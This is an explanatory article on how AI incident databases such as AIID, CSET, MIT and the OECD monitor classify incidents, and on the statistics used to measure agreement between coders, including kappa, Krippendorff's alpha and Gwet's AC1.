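# How reliably people classify AI incidents and risks into taxonomy categories

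## What it means to classify an AI incident or risk

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes to harm, as when a driverless car hits a pedestrian or a false face-recognition match leads to an arrest. Several organisations collect public reports of these events in databases and sort them by the kind of harm, its cause, whether anyone intended it and how serious it was. Researchers collect and sort AI risks, which are descriptions of harm that might occur, in a similar way. A taxonomy is the set of categories and their definitions. A codebook is the set of written rules for applying the taxonomy, and a coder is the person or language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that applies them.

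Most people see only totals from these databases, such as the number of incidents last year that involved discrimination. Each total depends on many small decisions by coders, and it means little if another coder would have decided differently.

### From a news story to a database record

In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian worker over a Facebook post that said "good morning" in Arabic. Haaretz reported that Facebook's automatic translation had turned the greeting into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* reproduces the Haaretz account. Other outlets also covered the arrest, including The Alternative Daily in *This Man Was Arrested For Posting 'Good Morning' On Facebook* (2017). The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative lists the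 episode as Incident 72 in its public archive, the AI Incident Database (AIID).

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out five tests that an event must pass before an editor gives it a number. The guide was written long after this arrest, but its tests can be applied to it. First, there must be a specific event, which the arrest is. Second, the editor must be able to identify an AI system, and Facebook's translator qualifies. Third, the system must have helped to cause the harm, which editors check by asking whether the same harm would probably have happened without it. The AI need not be the sole or main cause, so the arrest can still pass even though the police share the blame for not checking the original post. Fourth, the harm must go beyond ordinary inconvenience. A wrongful arrest does, but the event would have failed this test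 if the mistranslation had sat on the man's page without anyone acting on it. Fifth, at least one source must support the essential facts.

Editors then group reports of the same event under one incident number, and they have attached 26 news reports to this one. Under what Atherton and McGregor call the many-to-one rule, editors add a second outlet's story, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response to the existing record. A second arrest caused by the same fault would be a "variant", meaning a distinct event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. An editor may still open a new incident for it if merging the two would hide something important.

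The editor also writes a title, a date and a short description, and names who built the system, who used it and whom it harmed. For Incident 72, the AI Incident Database lists harmed parties ranging from one unnamed user to Arabic-speaking Facebook users in general. This step can introduce small errors. For example, the summary on a test copy of the site gives "hurt them" as the Hebrew translation, but Haaretz reported it as the English one. This error is harmless, but a coder who worked only from summaries would repeat any such mistakes.

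In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor use this same incident to show how a coder chooses categories. The coder starts with the system's goal, translation, which the news reports state outright. The coder then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, including one in which Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking", and draws on specialists' knowledge of how such systems work and fail. The news reports help a little by mentioning Facebook's recent switch to neural networks and the many dialects of Arabic. The coder then assigns two labels for the technology (neural network and distributional learning) and two for the failure (distributional bias and limited training data). Because outsiders could not inspect Facebook's system, such labels often rest on inference, so the coder marks each one "known" or "potential" to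 show how firm it is.

Severity is harder to define. Coders at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, count deaths and injuries. Under the rules in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, a scraped elbow and a lost limb each count as one injury, and an arrest that injures nobody adds to neither count. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* can score such an arrest because it rates ten types of harm separately, including harm to human rights, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A person or model still has to judge whether a wrongful arrest over a greeting is a 2 or a 4.

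### Incidents, hazards and risks

The databases define an incident differently. AIID's definition covers alleged harm and also near harm, where something outside the system prevented the damage. It includes an event in which a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one in which the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires that harm has occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the OECD's list of harms: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event a hazard if it could plausibly lead to one of these harms but has not done so.

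AIID's nearest equivalent to a hazard is an "issue", a harm that has not yet occurred or has not yet been detected. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) expected "hazard" to become the standard word and planned to align the two terms, but the 2026 guide still uses "issue". A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), classifies both actual and potential harms as incidents.

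A risk is more general than any of these. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects descriptions of risks from many published sources, so its coders classify passages about what could go wrong, while incident coders classify reports of events that have happened.

### Who does the coding

Human editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) decide which incidents to include and write each record. The database held 1,618 incidents by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The taxonomies are separate from these records. Outside groups contribute the taxonomies and remain responsible for them, according to the database's *List of taxonomies*. CSET had two people classify every incident independently, then had colleagues review the results and recheck a random selection. Measuring agreement requires this kind of independent double classification.

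AIAAIC and AIID accept submissions from the public. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes both as the work of small non-profits or volunteers.

The OECD AI Incidents Monitor relies on software to group news articles by event. It lists about 17,629 incidents and hazards, more than ten times AIID's total, and each entry comes with a written justification. According to a passage marked "AI generated" in OECD's *Meta Dismantles Iranian AI-Driven Influence Network Targeting US Citizens* (2026), the event is an incident because an AI system produced the content and communities suffered harm as a result. The labels and justifications do not always agree. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) is labelled "AI hazard", but according to the justification beneath one of its articles, the story is neither an incident nor a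 hazard.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from AIID and uses a language model to classify them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the number of incidents as 1,600, and the Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) lists five classifications for each: severity, risk level under the European Union's AI Act, cause, domain and subdomain. AIID also shows MIT labels on its pages, under the heading "Machine-Classified".

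### Taxonomies of harm and taxonomies of cause

Sidhu and colleagues divide the main taxonomies by what coders use them to find out: what harm an incident did, or why it happened.

| Taxonomy | What the coder decides | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm Taxonomy | What harm occurred or threatened | Tangible: physical injury, financial loss, physical damage. Intangible: detrimental content, unequal treatment, violations of rights or democratic norms |
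| MIT domain taxonomy | Which area of risk the case belongs to | Seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; AI system safety, failures and limitations. These divide into 24 subdomains |
| Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) | What the system was for, how it worked, why it failed | Short labels that coders can add to over time |
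| MIT causal taxonomy | Who or what caused it, whether on purpose, and when | Entity: human, AI, other. Intent: intentional, unintentional, other. Timing: before deployment, after deployment, other |

The CSET scheme requires four elements: an entity (someone or something), a harm to it or a reasonable chance of one, an AI system, and a direct link that the coder can draw between the harm and the system's behaviour. Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, from intangible harm such as psychological distress, because people agree more readily about tangible harm. They also grade how close the harm came to happening. For example, suppose a self-driving car fails to detect a red light. If it hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is an issue, since the same fault could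 injure someone another day. The version for AIID drops this grading for intangible harms, because news reports seldom contain enough detail to support it.

AIAAIC's taxonomy also belongs with the harm group; the repository announced that work on it would start in June 2023. The MIT domain taxonomy fits that group less neatly than the usual description suggests, because it lists a harm, "misinformation", alongside sources of harm such as "malicious actors" and "AI system safety, failures and limitations". A label from this taxonomy can therefore omit the harm, as it does for another Facebook translation error. In 2020 the site rendered the Chinese president's name as an obscenity on a Burmese politician's page. In the AI Incident Database's *Facebook Gave Vulgar English Translation of Chinese President's Name*, CSET's coders answered "yes" to whether an intangible harm had occurred. The MIT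 label puts the case under system failures, in the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness", which describes the software fault but not the insult.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which independent coders give the same item the same category. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two coders agree. Validity is the degree to which the category is the right one, and coders can agree on a wrong category.

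Coders can agree with each other and still be wrong. Hoffmann and Frase discuss a 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless metro train hit a wall. They explain that staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check and that the train's AI had no part in the crash. Suppose two coders read only that a driverless train had crashed, and both record a harm caused by an AI system. Both are wrong under CSET's rule, and a third coder who read the same headline would probably make the same mistake. Coders who share a source, a misleading instruction or a habit of mind tend to make the same mistakes, and these raise measured agreement just as shared correct answers do.

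If a question allows only one right answer and two coders give different ones, at least one of them is wrong. Low agreement is therefore enough to show that many labels are incorrect, although coders who agree can still both be wrong.

### One label or several

In single-label coding, the coder must choose one category per item. The MIT tracker does this within each taxonomy, so an incident gets one domain and one subdomain. In multi-label coding, the coder assigns as many categories as apply. GMF permits several labels for a single failure, and CSET's coders answer a separate question for each kind of harm.

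The choice between one label and several matters for a case like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-prediction system that wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Many fell into debt, and the system also treated a second nationality as a sign of risk. Hoffmann and Frase record two harms, financial loss and unequal treatment. A coder who can assign only one label has to omit one of these harms, so two coders who agree on the facts may still choose different labels. Allowing several labels lets coders record both harms, but category totals then add up to more than the number of incidents, and two coders can agree on some labels and not others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has suggested a middle option for future work, in which a model would score how relevant every category is to each incident.

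AIID goes further by hosting several whole taxonomies side by side. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its founding premise is that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. This premise has considerable merit, since an engineer can classify the 2017 arrest as a case of limited training data and a lawyer as a violation of civil liberties without contradicting each other. It is a much weaker justification when two coders answer the same question differently using the same codebook. Under AIID's own *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), definitions should be clear enough to resolve disputes over classification.

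The human-made labels cover only part of the collection. CSET classified nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. That is fewer than one in five of the incidents AIID held by the summer of 2026, so a current breakdown of the whole database has to rely on the machine-made labels.

### Who uses the counts

The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists system architects, product developers, public relations managers, researchers and the general public among its users. The MIT tracker is intended for policymakers, and its figures have appeared in the 2026 World Disasters Report and in Time magazine. The AI Index Report, a yearly survey of the field, includes AIID's annual totals, and Our World in Data takes them from there for its public chart, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*. The chart's figures for past years change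 as editors add older cases.

Atherton and McGregor, who keep incident records, advise against treating incident counts as comparative safety rates without knowing how widely people use the systems. They add that merging two duplicate names in the database can change a company's total even when no new incident has occurred. Counts also depend on where editors look. Atherton reports that the incidents AIID added between May and July 2026 include a cluster from Kosovo partly because he noticed reports of manipulated election videos and searched back through the local press for more.

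## How agreement between coders is measured

Percent agreement, also called exact match, is the share of incidents on which two coders agree. It includes matches that happen by luck. Two coders who answered yes or no by tossing coins would match about half the time. Statisticians have proposed several coefficients that subtract this chance agreement, each with a different way of estimating it. For rare kinds of harm, the same set of answers can score as poor on one coefficient and excellent on another.

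Suppose two coders answer two questions about the same 100 incidents: did anyone intend the harm, and did the incident disrupt critical infrastructure?

| Question | Both yes | Both no | Only coder A says yes | Only coder B says yes | Percent agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| Infrastructure | 2 | 90 | 4 | 4 | 92% |

Percent agreement is higher for infrastructure, mostly because both coders answer no for nearly every incident. Each coder labels six incidents as infrastructure, but only two of those incidents get the label from both.

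### Subtracting chance agreement

Most of the corrected coefficients have the same form:

coefficient = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, written as a fraction, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator, Po − Pe, is the agreement the coders reached beyond chance, and the denominator, 1 − Pe, is the most they could have reached beyond chance. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative number means less than expected by chance.

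Scott's pi, which dates from 1955, pools the two coders' answers. If p is the share of all answers that fall in a category, then:

Pe (Scott) = the sum of p² over all categories

This assumes that both coders, if they were guessing, would pick each category at the same rate. Cohen's kappa, from 1960, lets each coder keep their own rate:

Pe (Cohen) = the sum over all categories of (coder A's share × coder B's share)

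On the intent question, each coder says yes to 50 incidents. Two people answering at random at that rate would both say yes 25% of the time and both say no 25% of the time, so Pe is 0.50. Pi and kappa are both (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Pi and kappa differ when one coder uses a category more than the other. If coder A says yes to 60 incidents and coder B says yes to only 40 of those 60, they still match on 80 incidents. Pi stays at 0.60 but kappa rises to 0.62, because coders who say yes at different rates would match less often by chance. This is an odd property in a measure of agreement, and Feinstein and Cicchetti described a version of it in 1990. It is especially a problem for databases that publish totals, since kappa is slightly higher even though coder A now reports 50% more intentional incidents than coder B.

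Fleiss' kappa handles more than two coders. Despite its name, it extends Scott's pi (Gwet, 2008, *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*). For each incident, the researcher calculates the share of coder pairs who match. If two of three coders say yes and one says no, only one of the three possible pairs matches, so the incident scores 1/3. Po is the average of these scores, and Pe comes from applying Scott's formula to all the coders' pooled answers. Every incident needs the same number of labels, though different coders may label different incidents.

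Real projects often break that rule, because coders join late or skip incidents. Krippendorff's alpha allows for gaps and for any number of coders. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, writes it in terms of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. For unordered categories, De is the probability that two labels drawn at random without replacement from all the labels will differ. The infrastructure question has 200 labels, 12 yes and 188 no, so De = (2 × 12 × 188) / (200 × 199) = 0.113. The coders disagree on 8% of incidents, so alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.113, or about 0.29.

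When there are two coders and no missing labels, alpha is nearly the same as Scott's pi, because both pool the coders' answers. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that the only difference is that alpha doesn't put the first label back before drawing the second, which multiplies the expected disagreement by 200/199 in this example. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, incorrectly equates alpha with Cohen's kappa under the same conditions.

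Gwet's AC1 starts from another idea of chance. Gwet supposes that a coder either knows the answer or tosses a coin, and that a match counts as chance only if at least one coder tossed. Such matches happen on half of the incidents where someone tossed. Nobody can observe how many incidents that is, so Gwet estimates it from the answers: an even split suggests a lot of guessing, and a lopsided split suggests that the coders were sure. If p is the pooled share of yes answers, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), and half of that gives:

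Pe (Gwet) = 2p(1 − p)

With q categories, Pe becomes the sum of p(1 − p) over all categories, divided by q − 1.

The estimate is crude when answers split evenly. On the intent question, it implies that at least one coder guessed on every incident. The coders would then be expected to match on about 50 incidents, but they matched on 80. Gwet defends the estimate mainly for lopsided splits, where it differs most from the older coefficients.

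| Measure | What counts as chance | Intent | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | No correction | 80% | 92% |
| Scott's pi | Random answers at one pooled rate | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Cohen's kappa | Random answers at each coder's own rate | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Fleiss' kappa | As Scott's pi, for any fixed number of coders | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two labels drawn from the pool without replacement | 0.60 | 0.29 |
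| Gwet's AC1 | Coin tosses on some incidents | 0.60 | 0.91 |

### The prevalence paradox

Kappa is low for infrastructure because chance agreement is high. Two people who each said yes to a random 6% of incidents would both say no 88.4% of the time and both say yes 0.4% of the time, so they would agree on 88.7% of incidents by chance. Agreement could exceed chance by at most about 11 percentage points, and the coders exceeded it by only three.

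Feinstein and Cicchetti drew attention to this combination of high agreement and low kappa, now known as the prevalence paradox. Prevalence is the share of items that belong to a category. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* gives two examples in which a pair of rheumatologists judged whether a disease had progressed. They agreed on 38 of 46 cases in both examples, but kappa was 0.63 when they saw progression in 37% of cases and lower when they saw it in 80%.

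Kappa is sometimes zero or negative. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which used social media posts to study AI harms, reports a kappa of 0.000 on some samples where one annotator gave the same answer every time. If one coder always says yes, the number of matches depends only on how often the other says yes. Cohen's formula predicts the same number of matches from chance, so kappa is zero. In an example from Gwet, the raters agree on 94% of 125 cases, but Scott's pi is −0.03.

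Gwet considers such results a defect. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Gwet objects that the older formulas use every rating to estimate chance agreement, as though coders had made all of them at random. The same paper cites a reply by Kraemer and colleagues, who say that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the items are very alike. On this view the low kappa is correct, because if almost no incidents involve infrastructure, the coders have had few opportunities to show that they can recognise one that does.

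The choice between kappa and AC1 can greatly change the measured agreement. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators judging answers to queries said yes to the question "Complete" only 11.8% of the time. Kappa for that question was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, make the most damaging case against AC1. They point out that 2p(1 − p), which AC1 subtracts from observed agreement, is the probability that two independent coders with the same habits will disagree. AC1 therefore rises as a category becomes rarer, even though agreement by chance becomes more likely. In their example, both coders say yes to 90% of items and disagree as often as those rates allow. They still agree on 80% of items, which gives an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11.

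The infrastructure question has the same problem. If the coders had both said no to the two incidents on which they both said yes, they would not agree on a single yes, and kappa would fall from 0.29 to −0.04, but AC1 would stay at 0.91. A table in UCSF's teaching text *Reliability and measurement error* gives a similar example: two radiologists read 200 scans and each calls five abnormal, but no scan is called abnormal by both. They agree on 95% of the scans, and AC1 works out at 0.95.

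AC1 seems ill-suited to rare categories in incident databases. People usually consult a rare category to find the incidents in it, and AC1 can be very high even when two coders would list entirely different incidents. A high AC1 does reflect real agreement about the many incidents outside the category, but percent agreement already shows that. Kappa is also a weak measure for rare categories, because one or two incidents can change it a lot. It is safest to publish the four counts (both yes, both no and the two kinds of split), so that anyone can calculate any of the coefficients.

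Those counts also give two simpler figures. Positive agreement is twice the number of shared yeses divided by the total number of yeses from both coders, and negative agreement is the same calculation for noes. For infrastructure, positive agreement is 4/12, or 33%, and negative agreement is 180/188, or 96%. For the intent question, both are 80%.

### Partial credit on severity scales

Percent agreement and ordinary kappa treat all disagreements alike. That makes little sense for severity, where a 2 against a 3 is a smaller dispute than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses the quadratic version, in which the credit for a pair of scores is:

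credit = 1 − (difference between the scores / largest possible difference)²

*PrivDev* (2026), which concerns labels for the types of data that software handles, applies the same weights in AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered categories. The largest possible difference between two ratings on a five-point scale is 4. Linear weights, a common alternative, give less credit when two ratings differ slightly.

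| Difference between scores | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic credit | 1 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Linear credit | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

Researchers apply these credits to both observed and expected agreement, then use the usual formula. With quadratic weights, they can more simply average the squared differences between each incident's two scores, divide that by the average expected by chance, and subtract the result from 1.

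Suppose both coders use all five levels equally often and give identical scores to 60 of 100 incidents. Ordinary kappa is then 0.50, however far apart the other 40 pairs of scores are. The average squared difference expected by chance is 4. If those 40 pairs are one level apart, the observed average is 0.4 and weighted kappa is 0.90. If they are three levels apart, the observed average is 3.6 and weighted kappa is 0.10.

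Quadratic weights can overstate agreement, however. If coder A spreads incidents evenly over levels 1 to 4 and coder B always scores one level higher, they never give the same score, yet their quadratic weighted kappa is 0.71. A database that reported average severity, or the number of incidents at level 4 and above, would get quite different results from each coder. The formula also treats all steps between levels as equal, so a disagreement over whether harm was negligible or minor lowers kappa as much as one over whether it was catastrophic. Reports of weighted kappa should therefore include the exact-match rate and, preferably, each coder's average score.

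### Comparing sets of labels

Exact match is very strict when coders may assign several labels. For the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, one coder might record both financial loss and unequal treatment, and another only financial loss. Exact match scores this as complete disagreement, although both coders recorded financial loss.

The Jaccard index measures overlap as the number of labels both coders chose divided by the number at least one of them chose, so here it is 1/2. MASI (Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items) multiplies the Jaccard index by a factor that depends on the kind of overlap. The factor is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one set contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label the other lacks, and 0 if they share no labels.

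| Coder A | Coder B | Exact match | Jaccard | MASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial loss, unequal treatment | Financial loss, unequal treatment | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Financial loss, unequal treatment | Financial loss | No | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Financial loss, unequal treatment | Financial loss, privacy violation | No | 1/3 | 1/9 |

MASI is gentler on a coder who has merely left something out than on two coders who have each seen something different.

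Another approach is to treat each category as a separate yes/no question and average the agreement across categories, which is called Hamming agreement. This counts labels that both coders left out as agreement. Menzner and Leidner illustrate the danger with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. People may disagree about which animal it shows, but they all agree that it is not a horse or a cow, so adding more animals to the list raises agreement without making anyone more reliable. In other work, shared omissions are valuable. If two aircraft engineers both check for a defect and leave its box unticked, their agreement is evidence that the defect is absent.

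Unused categories can raise AC1, which matters in practice for long taxonomies. In Menzner and Leidner's worked example, three annotators looked for 31 kinds of bias in four sentences from news articles and never used 20 of them. AC1 was 0.90 with all 31 categories and 0.65 with only the 11 used. The coefficient based on Scott's definition of chance agreement was 0.23 both times, because unused categories don't affect it. Four sentences are far too few to judge the annotators, but the calculation works the same way for any number of sentences.

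Jaccard and MASI do not correct for chance. Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who applied each label at random 80% of the time, and the simulated annotators' average MASI was 0.79. Researchers can correct for chance by using 1 − MASI or 1 − Jaccard as the measure of disagreement in Krippendorff's alpha.

### How a good overall figure hides a bad category

Suppose two coders place each of 100 incidents in one of three categories. They agree on 90, and kappa is 0.82. The last column below gives the kappa for each category, with the other two categories counted as "no".

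| Category | Chosen by coder A | Chosen by coder B | Chosen by both | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 48 | 48 | 45 | 0.88 |
| Fraud | 46 | 46 | 44 | 0.92 |
| Environmental harm | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.11 |

The coders barely agree on what environmental harm is, but this hardly affects the overall coefficient because the category carries about 10% of the total weight. Menzner and Leidner show that the overall coefficient is a weighted average of the coefficients for each category. Each category's weight is 2p(1 − p), where p is its share of the labels, so the weight is greatest when p is one half and approaches zero for very rare categories.

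Matching totals can also hide disagreement between coders. Each coder labels six incidents as environmental, so a chart of either coder's labels would look the same, but only one incident is on both lists.

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends checking the coefficient for each category, because the prevalence paradox can also affect a single category without being noticed. Even in Menzner and Leidner's small example, the coefficients ranged from −0.13 for "political bias" to 1.00 for "faulty analogy". In a taxonomy with as many subdomains as MIT's 24, several are likely to be so rare that an overall figure indicates almost nothing about how well coders agree on them.

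### What counts as good agreement

Two sets of thresholds are most common in the literature. Landis and Koch proposed labels for kappa in 1977: poor below 0, slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. The MIT AI Risk Initiative applies these labels to its incident classifications. Krippendorff set stricter thresholds for alpha, requiring at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and at least 0.667 for tentative ones. A coefficient of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale but too low for even a tentative conclusion under Krippendorff's thresholds.

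In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two coders independently classified 150 AI incidents involving children, and the researchers calculated agreement before any discussion. Alpha for the causes of failure was only 0.67, so the researchers applied the stricter thresholds and called every finding that relied on those labels provisional. The timing of the calculation matters as much as the threshold, because coders who have already settled their differences will agree almost completely.

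Both scales are conventions, with no mathematical basis for their exact cutoffs. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports that Landis and Koch acknowledged their divisions were arbitrary but still recommended them as a guide. Krippendorff's 0.80 comes from experience in content analysis, where correlations between hand-coded variables tended to be statistically insignificant when coders were less reliable than that.

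The labels also do not carry over from one coefficient to another. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial") for the same diagnoses. Vach and Gerke argue that researchers should not apply the Landis and Koch labels to AC1 at all, and criticise advice to switch coefficients while keeping the labels. A team that chooses its coefficient after seeing the results can nearly always get a better label, so Menzner and Leidner advise choosing in advance.

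A sensible threshold for agreement depends on how the labels will be used. Labels that help readers browse a database can be useful even with many errors, but supporting a claim that one kind of harm has risen by 10% in a year requires far more reliable coding.

### How many incidents a study needs

Agreement measured on a sample is an estimate of how often the coders would agree on the whole database. If two coders match on 7 of 10 incidents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.89, so their agreement could be poor or very good. (An interval calculated this way contains the true rate in about 95% of samples.) With 70 matches in 100, the interval narrows to between 0.60 and 0.78, and with 700 in 1,000, to between 0.67 and 0.73. The MIT AI Risk Initiative makes a similar point about its own sample of ten, where reclassifying one incident changes exact match by 0.10.

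Chance-corrected coefficients are often even less certain. For the intent question, with 100 incidents, the standard large-sample formula gives a confidence interval for kappa of 0.44 to 0.76. For infrastructure, the interval is roughly −0.07 to 0.65, which ranges from "poor" to "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. This interval is wide because the coders rarely answered yes. If both had answered yes instead of no for just one incident, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.39.

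Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that the usual variance formula for Fleiss' kappa, which packages such as SPSS have included, cannot produce valid confidence intervals. Older formulas of this kind assume that the coders' answers are unrelated, but researchers who measure agreement normally want to show that the answers are related. Bootstrapping avoids this assumption. The researcher draws incidents at random from the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then recalculates the coefficient. Doing this many times shows how much the coefficient varies.

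Researchers can also calculate beforehand how large a sample they need. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how doctors read scans of artificial joints, needed 59 cases for a 90% chance of detecting that kappa was different from 0.50. The required number rises steeply as the kappa that researchers expect approaches 0.50.

Calculations like this cover one coefficient for one question. A team that wanted 50 examples to check a category containing 6% of incidents would have to double-code more than 800 incidents chosen at random. It could double-code fewer by deliberately picking more incidents that seem to belong to the category, but this makes the category more common in the sample than in the database, which usually raises kappa. The team would then need to weight the incidents back to their true proportions before presenting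 the figure as the reliability of the whole database.

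## How far coders agree on AI incidents

Published figures for agreement between people classifying AI incidents range from 0.31, for severity in a small pilot at MIT, to 0.74, for a mixture of labels in a large news dataset called RiskNet. Both are below the 0.80 that Krippendorff requires for firm conclusions. Several other teams had two people code every incident but reported no agreement coefficient.

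### Coders who worked independently

To find out whether language models classify incidents as consistently as people do, the MIT AI Risk Initiative first measured how consistent people are. For its pilot, published in June 2026, it chose ten incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID), one from each of the seven MIT domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the original reports and classified every incident under all five of the tracker's taxonomies. They followed the same criteria as the model and were told to ignore anything they already knew about the case. They compared their answers only after both had finished.

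Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for EU AI Act risk level, which runs from minimal to unacceptable. Cause, domain and subdomain have no natural order, so the Initiative measured agreement on them by exact match, without correcting for chance.

The severity figure is based on 100 pairs of scores, from two reviewers who each scored ten incidents on ten types of harm. This is much weaker evidence than scores for 100 separate incidents, because a reviewer who misread the story of one incident could have got several of its scores wrong.

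A kappa of 0.31 is also compatible with the reviewers usually giving the same score. Most incidents probably involve only a few of the ten types of harm, which would put most scores at the bottom of the scale. Suppose that, in 100 cases, both reviewers give a 1 in 84 and a 3 in four. In the other 12, one gives a 1 and the other a 3, with each reviewer giving the higher score six times. They match on 88% of scores, but their weighted kappa is 0.33.

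The figure for EU risk level is even harder to interpret because it comes from just ten pairs of ratings. If two reviewers use all four levels and match on nine incidents, but one rates the tenth "minimal" and the other rates it "unacceptable", their weighted kappa is about 0.57. Two reviewers who match on only one incident and are one level apart on the other nine can score 0.61. The pilot's 0.56 could therefore reflect one serious disagreement or many small ones.

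The Initiative suggests that the reviewers disagreed because they had different experience, the incident reports were incomplete, and the taxonomies call for judgement about severity, causes and regulation. Ten incidents are too few to show which reason matters most.

Jiao and colleagues used a larger sample and chose it at random. Of the 1,331 incidents involving children in their collection, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor and the rest from AIAAIC and AIID. Coders gave each incident one category for harm to the child, one for harm to society and one for the main failure behind it. If the reports did not confirm that harm had fully occurred, coders recorded a plausible worst case and flagged the incident. The team calculated agreement on 150 incidents before the two coders discussed them. Alpha was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes, and Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for the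 worst-case flag.

If the 150 incidents had the same mix of categories as the full collection, these coefficients imply that the coders chose different harm categories for about 20% of incidents and different failure modes for about 27%. If both coders used the yes/no flag at similar rates, its kappa of 0.58 means that they matched on at least 79% of incidents. They probably agreed more often on the flag than on the failure mode, even though the flag has the lower coefficient, because guesses match more often when there are only two possible answers and the correction for chance is therefore larger.

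With 150 incidents, each alpha is uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction, so the gap between 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures may not mean that the coders found harms easier to classify. The team treated only its findings about failures as provisional, but the same caution would be reasonable for its findings about harms.

The study also leaves out agreement figures that readers need. It gives one alpha for harm categories, although coders assigned two kinds of category, and none for the narrower harm types within each category, even though some of its most prominent results are counts of those types, such as 316 incidents of sexualisation. The two coders worked independently on everything after a pilot batch, so the team could have measured agreement on far more than 150 incidents and reported it for each of the larger categories.

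The paper also does not specify whether the team used the version of alpha for unordered categories or the one for quantities. The team's software converted category names to numbers before it calculated alpha. If it treated those numbers as quantities, it would have counted confusing category 1 with category 9 as a worse mistake than confusing it with category 2, even though the numbering is arbitrary.

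### Coders who began with a model's labels

The highest coefficient, a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, comes from *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), in which experts started from labels proposed by a language model. The project used software to group 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents, then labelled 2,285 incidents. The model based its proposals on five news summaries per incident. Two experts reviewed and refined the proposed labels for each incident using written guidelines, and a third settled their disagreements.

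That single figure covers several different decisions. Each incident received one of four EU risk levels, one of eight combinations of entity, intent and timing, and one or more domains. Readers cannot tell from the overall figure whether agreement was, for example, excellent on timing but poor on risk level. Cohen's kappa in its usual form also compares a single label from each of two coders, and the paper does not explain how the team applied it to incidents with several domains.

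A more serious problem is that the experts' judgments may not have been independent in the way that measuring reliability requires. Zhang and colleagues say the experts annotated independently, which presumably means they did not consult each other. But if both started from the same proposed label, they could agree simply because neither changed it.

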